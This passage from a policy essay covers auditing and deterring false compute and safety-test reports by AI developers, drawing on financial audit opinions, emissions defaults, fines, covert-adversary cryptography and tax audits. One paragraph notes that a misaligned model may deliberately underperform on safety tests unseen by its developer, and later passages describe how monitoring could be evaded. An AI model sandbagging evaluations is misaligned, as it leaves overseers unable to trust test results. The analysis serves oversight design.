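- A **disclaimer of opinion** means that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence, and that the possible errors are serious enough to affect the accounts as a whole.

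American auditors have similar options under PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which lets them report that they can't express an opinion.

The auditor's choice depends on whether a problem is "material", meaning large enough to matter to readers, and whether it is "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if it spreads beyond particular items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns information that readers need to understand the accounts.

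For a developer that reports 8×10²⁴ operations and claims to be under 10²⁵, an error is material to that claim if it could reach 2×10²⁴. Suppose the developer had 4,000 H100s and lost two days of logs. At 50% utilisation, those chips could have performed about 3.4×10²³ operations, so an auditor who had verified everything else could still confirm that the model was under the threshold. The auditor might qualify an opinion on the exact figure if the missing days were material to that figure. In the example with a capacity of 1.8×10²⁵, the unexplained 4×10²⁴ could put the total over the threshold, so the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion. An adverse opinion would require evidence that the developer had exceeded the threshold, such as records of the missing jobs.

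The accounting rules also limit how a company can use an unfavourable report. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on part of them in the same report. A similar rule would stop a developer from advertising that an auditor had verified all 500 entries in its log when the auditor couldn't confirm the total. Under the accounting rules, the auditor must also explain why the evidence was insufficient, and may say only that the company hired it to audit the accounts, not that it audited them.

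If managers withhold evidence, the auditor asks them to release it. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee the company, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is none and the possible errors are material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit where the law allows and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that auditors treat a company's refusal of access as evidence against it unless the company adequately justifies the refusal. They cite the international version of this standard as a precedent. But under IAASA's version, a refusal isn't evidence that the accounts are wrong. It leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or a withdrawal, whereas an adverse opinion needs positive evidence of error. Nuclear inspections are a closer precedent because, as Baker and colleagues note, inspectors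 can presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation. They add that an agreement on AI could also make the refusal itself a breach.

If an auditor issues a disclaimer, investors can decide for themselves whether to keep their shares, but a regulator still has to decide whether the duties for large models apply.

### Letting the law choose the default

Legislators could extend the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk to models whose compute can't be confirmed. The presumption currently applies once a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, so it doesn't clearly apply if nobody can establish whether a model has passed that threshold. Under the extension, a developer that couldn't support a figure below the threshold would take on the duties until it could.

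American law already treats missing air pollution data in a similar way. Some plants that burn fuel have to measure their sulphur dioxide emissions every hour, and a regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, sets what they must report when data are missing. If a plant's monitor has been working between 80% and 90% of the time, the operator must enter the highest reading from the previous 720 hours of good data. Below 80%, the operator must enter the highest concentration the plant could produce. A plant with poor records therefore has to report more pollution than it probably emitted.

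A compute rule could use the same sliding scale. A developer with a few hours missing from its records would count them at the highest rate its chips had recently achieved, while one with large gaps would count them at the highest rate the chips could reach. This would reward each improvement in record-keeping, which a single yes-or-no default would not.

The European Commission already uses a default when the compute used to train a model is unknown. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed one, which is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk. The limit is then a third of that, or about 3.3×10²⁴ operations.

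The law could also make one measurement final, as election law does with the hand count. Utilisation is hard to verify but chip-hours are comparatively easy, so legislators could write the threshold in chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million H100-hours. A developer that spent fewer hours than that on training would be under the threshold by definition, and an auditor with reliable meters could confirm the developer's report of chip-hours or correct it if it was false.

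But the measurement would sometimes settle a case incorrectly. A developer that trained for 5.6 million chip-hours at 52% utilisation would count as under the limit, although it had performed 1.04×10²⁵ operations. Another that needed 7.5 million chip-hours because it ran at 30% utilisation would count as over the limit, although it had performed only 8.0×10²⁴ operations. The law would also need a new conversion rate for each type of chip, and somebody would still have to decide which hours were training.

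For a safety test, a regulation could specify the prompts, the settings, the number of runs and the panel whose grading is final. Such a rule would have prevented any argument over whether OpenAI's o3 solved 25% or 10% of a set of mathematics problems, because only one set of conditions would have counted. But developers would have a reason to prepare specifically for the specified test.

### Cost, secrecy and fairness

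One objection to deeper audits is their cost. Several million dollars a year is small beside a $100 million training run, but the hypothetical developer near the European threshold spent only about $11 million on its run. Even a level 1 audit would add roughly 3% to 5% to that. Regulators would also need money for staff. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared audits in nine high-risk industries in *Public vs Private Bodies* and estimated that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. They call this a rough first estimate, but it is far more than the 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit.

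One reply is that only unconfirmed reports would need the deeper audit. With a legal default, the developer could also avoid that audit by accepting the duties for large models instead of disputing the number. That is a reasonable bargain if the duties cost less than the audit. It is less attractive to a small company if they don't, and small companies are the most likely to be near the threshold.

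Companies also have good reasons to protect their models, data and methods, and privacy law or export controls may restrict what they can show an outsider. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing practices from other industries. Before a merger, for example, companies often let a separate "clean team" examine confidential files in a closed environment and keep that team away from commercial decisions. Auditors of AI companies could work on the developer's premises, use monitored computers, divide the material so that no one person sees everything, and accept legal liability for leaks. Stein and colleagues think public bodies should be directly involved in the tests that need the most sensitive access, partly because of the information those tests could expose.

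Some of the substitutes require the developer to reveal few secrets. To calculate the most computation a developer's chips could have done, an auditor needs to know how many chips there were, how long they ran and how efficiently they could have worked, but doesn't need access to the model. Checking the list of other work requires the developer to reveal more. If a developer still refuses on grounds of secrecy, Brundage and colleagues propose a fair process for settling the dispute, so that neither the developer nor the auditor decides alone whether the refusal is justified.

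The objection that a default rule is unfair is harder to answer. An honest developer with inefficient chips or a damaged log could face the same duties as one that had lied. The usual defence is that the developer controls the records and can keep better ones, whereas the regulator can't create them afterwards. This defence is reasonable for lost logs, but weaker when the doubt comes from a cautious estimate of what the chips could have done, because good records of the declared jobs may not rule out undeclared ones.

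The harm is smaller if the default imposes only safety duties. A regulator can reasonably require a developer to test and secure its model because the compute figure is in doubt, but a fine for false reporting should require evidence that the report was false. The European Commission's guidelines already separate safety duties from fines to some extent. If the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, the duties begin when it informs the provider. If the provider failed to notify the Commission that its model had crossed the threshold, the duties apply from when the model crossed it, and the provider may also face a fine.

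A developer covered by the default could also argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, which is the Commission's test for an exception. The Commission considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a model near 10²⁵ should have a better case than one far above it. The Commission also expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise over time. The developer could respond to a draft of any rejection before the decision became final, but under the current guidelines it would have to carry out the duties while it waited.

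## Could random audits deter false reports they cannot correct?

Random audits can also deter false reports by making them too risky. A tax office audits only a small share of returns and leaves most false ones uncorrected, but a taxpayer who fears a heavy fine may still file honestly. Similarly, a real chance of exposure and a large enough penalty might stop an AI developer from sending a false report, even if nobody could carry out a full recount.

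### The deterrence condition

A developer that cares only about money will report honestly if

p × F > G

Here p is the chance that auditors prove the report false and the developer pays the penalty, F is the size of that penalty, and G is what the developer gains by lying. Suppose a false compute report would save $10 million in safety testing and delays. If p is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $50 million to deter the lie.

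This assumes that the developer keeps the $10 million even if auditors expose the lie. If the regulator can take the gain away, for example by making the developer do the testing after all, the developer gains from lying only 80% of the time, and a penalty above $40 million is enough.

A sample may fail to confirm a false report far more than 20% of the time. But a fine requires evidence that the report was false, so p includes only the cases in which auditors find that evidence.

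### Covert adversaries

Cankaya's system for monitoring data centres, which checks random samples of recorded network traffic, relies on this condition. Cankaya takes it from the cryptographic idea of a covert adversary, which Aumann and Lindell developed in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010). They study protocols that let several parties compute a joint result, such as the winner of an auction, without showing one another their private data. Most earlier protocols assumed either that everyone would follow the rules or that a cheat would do anything to succeed. Aumann and Lindell argue that many companies and governments fall in between, because they are willing to cheat but being caught would embarrass them and damage their reputations.

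A protocol that meets Aumann and Lindell's definition has a deterrence factor, ε, between 0 and 1. Whatever the cheat tries, the honest parties' chance of exposing it must be at least ε times its chance of succeeding. If ε is one half, a cheat with a 10% chance of succeeding has at least a 5% chance of being exposed.

One of their protocols includes a small random audit. The first party prepares ten scrambled copies of the computation. The second opens nine at random to check that they are correct, then uses the tenth. If the first party has tampered with one copy, it escapes detection only if that copy is left unopened, so the deterrence factor is about 0.9. This takes much less computing than protocols that prevent cheating altogether, but a cheat who isn't caught may still learn the other party's secrets or change the result.

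Cankaya applies the same reasoning to rival governments. A country that wants to stay hidden has to escape every check, because inspectors need to catch it only once, whereas a country that attacks openly can try as often as it likes. Inspectors can therefore combine several imperfect methods until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

A commenter on the draft questioned whether the argument covers AI models that act against their developer's wishes. Deterrence works on someone who cares about the consequences of being caught, and a misaligned model may not. This matters for safety tests because a model may deliberately underperform without its developer knowing. A fine gives the model no reason to stop, though it does encourage the developer to look harder for such behaviour.

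### What the current fines could deter

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page on the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the fine for negligent as well as intentional breaches, and also for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Under California's SB 53, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can bring a case.

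For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the difference is enormous:

| | EU AI Act | SB 53, one violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum fine | $1.5 billion | $1 million |
| Expected fine at 20% detection | $300 million | $200,000 |
| Expected fine at 67% detection | about $1 billion | about $670,000 |

With a 20% chance of detection, the maximum European fine outweighs any gain below $300 million. Most estimates of the cost of training Llama 3.1 405B, or of a training run at California's threshold, are below that amount, so the fine would deter a company that lied only to save on testing. It might not deter a company that lied to release a model sooner. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If a false report let it launch a month earlier and raised that month's revenue by 10%, it would gain about $420 million.

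SB 53's maximum fine is too low to deter false reports by itself. The expected fine of $200,000 is less than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the least thorough level of outside audit. California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to match the European maximum. The law's ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk, so it fits safety-test reports better than compute totals.

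In Europe, the maximum fine for a developer with less than €500 million in revenue is €15 million, because that is more than 3% of its turnover. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €3 million. That would seriously deter the hypothetical developer that spent about $11 million on its training run if the duties it avoided cost $1 million, but not if they cost $5 million.

All these figures are based on the maximum fine. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider how serious a breach was and to keep the fine proportionate. If the Commission won only half the cases in which auditors found a false report, and set the fine at a fifth of the maximum, the large company's expected fine would fall from $300 million to $30 million. Lost customers and bad publicity would also hurt a company that was caught, but nobody can reliably estimate in advance how much.

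### Five audits at 20%

A regulator that can't raise the fine can audit more often. If each audit has a 20% chance of exposing a false report, and the audits are independent, the chance that at least one of five does so is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Multiple audits help much more when they are independent. If all five auditors sample from a log that omits the developer's private text generation, the fifth is no more likely than the first to detect the omission. A cloud company's bills, staff interviews, replays of training segments and electricity checks have different weaknesses, so auditors may detect a lie with one method that they would miss with another.

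Samples much too small to confirm a report can also help deter false ones. The Code of Practice's minimum of five samples per safety test has only a 14% chance of catching a developer that misgraded 3% of the answers. If an outsider drew the samples and one falsified answer brought the maximum fine, the expected fine for the $50 billion company would still be about $210 million. But a single misgraded answer would look like a mistake, so a regulator would probably need to find several to justify a large fine.

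### Tax returns as a test of deterrence

Taxpayers also report their own figures to an authority that audits some of them at random. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment on how more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers responded to auditing. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

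The audits showed that evasion depended mainly on whether a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported the income to the authority. In a 2010 working-paper version of the study, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that third parties also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported about 95% of all income.

Danes reported their wages more accurately than their business income because false wages were easier to detect, not because they were more honest about wages. A misstated wage conflicts with the employer's report, and the tax authority can find the conflict without an audit. The chance of detection is close to 100%, so even a modest penalty is enough to deter misreporting.

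The random audits and threatening letters increased self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was little to improve. The letters worked better when they stated a higher chance of an audit. This supports the deterrence condition, at least for ordinary taxpayers and ordinary sums.

The pattern is similar in the United States, where taxpayers are far more likely to underreport income that nobody else reports to the tax agency, such as income from rents, royalties and their own businesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unpaid Federal Taxes and the Federal Tax Gap* (2023).

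For AI, the obvious equivalents of employers and banks are cloud providers and chip sellers. A cloud provider could report each customer's chip-hours to the regulator, and a chip seller could report the serial numbers of the chips each customer bought. If a developer left 4,000 rented chips out of its report, the regulator would find the discrepancy by comparing that report with the cloud provider's, without relying on a random audit.

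But these reports would cover only part of the compute total. The chips' utilisation and the purpose of each job would still be self-reported, like the income with a 37% evasion rate, so the regulator should concentrate its random audits on them. A developer that understands the system would also choose these items to lie about, for example by logging private text generation as customer service.

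The third party also has to be separate from the developer. A company that trains models in its own data centres has no cloud provider to report its chip-hours. A company that designs its own chips has no ordinary seller to report its purchases, though the factory that makes the chips could report how many it shipped. A cloud provider with a large investment in a developer has less reason to report that developer's chip-hours accurately than a bank has to report a depositor's interest.

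### Estimating what the audits miss

Even a thorough tax audit cannot be trusted as a full recount, because an examiner can check every line of a return and still miss cash payments that left no record. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accounts for this by estimating how much its examiners miss.

One of its early studies found that for every dollar of unreported income that examiners found without documents from third parties, another $2.28 went undetected. The agency then multiplied such findings by 3.28. In the late 1980s, the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a more refined method called detection-controlled estimation. Some examiners find more unreported income than others, even in similar cases. The amount found depends on both how much income is missing and how well the examiner can detect it, and the method uses data from many audits to separate the two.

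Suppose two examiners each receive 500 similar tax returns, chosen at random. One finds an average of $1,000 in unreported income per return and the other finds $600. The second examiner has probably missed an average of at least $400 per return. This comparison can't reveal income that every examiner misses, so an estimate of total unreported income also depends on assumptions about how much the best examiners miss.

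The IRS uses the method to adjust results from its National Research Program, which audits a random sample of individual returns. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the adjustment raises the estimate of tax lost each year to individual underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion. The IRS therefore assumes that its examiners miss almost half of the lost tax.

The adjustment has had its own problems. For the 2006 tax year, the IRS had too few recent audits for a full analysis and had to rely partly on data from 2001. GAO also found that the IRS had not studied why its examiners missed so much. GAO later noted that the IRS reported in July 2025 that it was developing a new method with an outside group, for a publication due in summer 2026.

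The tax agency therefore works without a perfect recount, using random audits to estimate how much tax is missing across the country and to deter underpayment. The estimate doesn't show which taxpayers owe the missing tax, so the agency can't use it to correct anyone's return. An election audit has to do more, because an estimate that 2% of reported winners really lost would be useless to the voters in any particular town.

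An AI regulator would struggle to copy the method, which needs thousands of audits by many examiners. It could instead plant false entries in practice files and count how many its auditors found. If they found 30 of 100 planted omissions, the regulator would have a rough basis for estimating p in the deterrence condition. The real chance of detection could be lower, because a company with millions of dollars at stake might hide an omission better than the people who wrote the practice files.

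### Where the comparison with tax is weak

The Danish taxpayers were mostly ordinary people, but frontier AI developers are more like the very rich. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* found that US random audits from 2006 to 2013 missed most of the sophisticated evasion through offshore intermediaries and pass-through businesses, whose profits count as their owners' income. Estimates based only on those audits therefore understated evasion by people with the highest incomes. A developer could similarly move computing to a foreign subsidiary or a partner company whose records the auditor doesn't see.

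Only a small number of companies have the computing power for frontier models, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A regulator can therefore audit every one of them each year and use random selection only to choose the records. But a dozen companies are too few to give it reliable statistics on evasion, and punishing one of them might mean restricting a product that millions of people use. A developer that expects the government to avoid such a restriction will be less deterred by the penalty.

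The stakes are much higher too. Under the deterrence condition, the fine has to grow with the gain, and the gain from being first with a much more capable model could exceed any fine a court would impose. The regulator would then have to rely on other penalties, such as taking the model off the market, or on raising the chance of detection.

The condition is hardest to meet when a government backs the false report. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies work together. Fines are then useless, since the government would be fining its own partner, and the penalty has to come from other countries, perhaps through sanctions or the collapse of the agreement. Third-party reports are also much less useful, because the cloud provider and the power company may be involved.

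Commenters on Cankaya's draft pointed out that a monitoring system catches cheating only on the machines it covers, so a government that can build a secret data centre can cheat there without risking an audit. One commenter argued that the proposal needs, at a minimum, chip tracking that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed, but left chip tracking out of the draft because he thinks it depends more on politics than on technology. Another commenter warned that if monitoring makes computing slow or expensive, honest and dishonest users will both have a reason to move their work elsewhere.

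### Fault or lie?

Everything so far assumes that an auditor can recognise a false record as a lie. Often the auditor will find only a mismatch, such as when rerunning a training segment doesn't give the recorded result. The developer may have falsified the record, a chip may have made a silent error, or the auditor's own software may be at fault. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem.

Even a very low fault rate will cause regular false alarms. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 checks a month and 0.1% of honest records fail because of technical faults. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is

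1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In Cankaya's table, 1,000 checks have the same 63% chance of catching a developer that falsifies 0.1% of its records. At these rates, a single mismatch is no better evidence of cheating than of a fault. An honest developer would have about 12 mismatches a year, so a rule that treated the first one as proof of cheating would punish nearly every developer within a year.

Cankaya acknowledges that deterrence is weaker if a cheat can plausibly blame a malfunction. Some of his checks would use AI programs to search sampled records for forbidden uses, and these programs are likely to raise false alarms. One commenter argued that a cheat could keep its violations rare enough that the number of alarms stayed normal, and let inspectors get used to dismissing the alarms. In that case, sampling more records would bring more alarms without making any one of them more convincing.

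Aumann and Lindell's mathematical model excludes this problem by definition. They require that the protocol have only a negligible chance of accusing an honest party, because otherwise a party caught cheating could blame an anomaly. They also require that all honest parties agree on who cheated, because without agreement those parties couldn't punish anyone. A cryptographic protocol can meet these conditions, but a data centre with tens of thousands of chips can't unless something is added to separate faults from lies.

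Counting mismatches over a longer period helps distinguish cheating from honest errors. Suppose 0.1% of honest records fail a check, and a cheat falsifies another 0.1%. Over a year of 12,000 checks, an honest developer would average 12 mismatches and the cheat would average 24. If the auditor investigates anyone with 20 or more, it will investigate an honest developer in about 2% of years and the cheat in about 82%. But the auditor has to know the honest fault rate in advance, and a bad batch of chips could raise it.

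The direction and size of the mismatches are also evidence. A developer that hides compute needs errors that lower the reported total. If faults are as likely to raise the total as to lower it, ten mismatches would all lower it by chance only about once in 1,000 cases. However, a broken meter that always reads low could produce the same pattern. The test also needs several mismatches, so it works best against large lies.

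### What an investigation would have to settle

Cankaya asks the two sides to test the system before they use it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. He also asks them to agree on a procedure in which the developer discloses more at each stage, until investigators can tell whether a technical error or malice caused a mismatch. He leaves the investigation out of the draft, partly because he considers it a political question. A commenter objected that it is also a technical question, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any investigation can establish.

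The procedure would first need to set how many apparently ordinary faults justify an investigation, such as the 20 mismatches a year in the example. The limit has to apply to the inspectors' equipment too. Cankaya notes that a malicious device could fail on purpose to leak a small amount of secret information to its owner, one bit at a time, so too many unexplained failures in that equipment should also raise suspicion.

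The parties would then have to decide what the developer must disclose at each stage. If a training segment fails a replay, the auditor might rerun it on a second machine to rule out a fault in the first, then check the neighboring segments, then ask for the chip's error logs and the original data. Staff interviews and access to messages might come last. The developer will want to reveal as little as possible at each stage, and the auditor will want the evidence preserved before anyone can change it. The rules therefore need deadlines and a duty to keep the relevant chips and records.

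Audits need a separate rule for lost records. Aumann and Lindell's basic definitions allow a protocol to treat a party that stops halfway as a cheat, even though an honest party's computer might crash. They argue that everyone can save their work to disk as they go, so an unrecoverable crash at a critical moment is highly suspicious. The same argument could apply to an AI developer that had agreed to keep backups, and would support Cankaya's rule that missing data mean a failed check.

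Someone also has to judge the case and impose the penalty, and that person probably didn't see the check fail. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free (2015)* points out that in Aumann and Lindell's original model, the honest party knows that the other has cheated but can't prove it to anyone else. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi extended the model to give the honest party a proof that any third party can check. An AI auditor would need comparable proof, such as a signed fingerprint and a record that plainly contradicts it, before a court could uphold a fine of $1.5 billion.

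Some investigations will end without an answer, although Cankaya aims for every one to reach a verdict of error or malice. A chip may have failed and been scrapped, or the only engineer who knew what a job was for may have left. If unresolved cases carry no penalty, a careful cheat will try to make every case unresolved, but if they bring the full fine, honest developers will be fined because a chip broke. The parties could instead agree on consequences short of a fine, such as more frequent checks for the following year or a legal default that applies the safety duties until the developer can support its figure.
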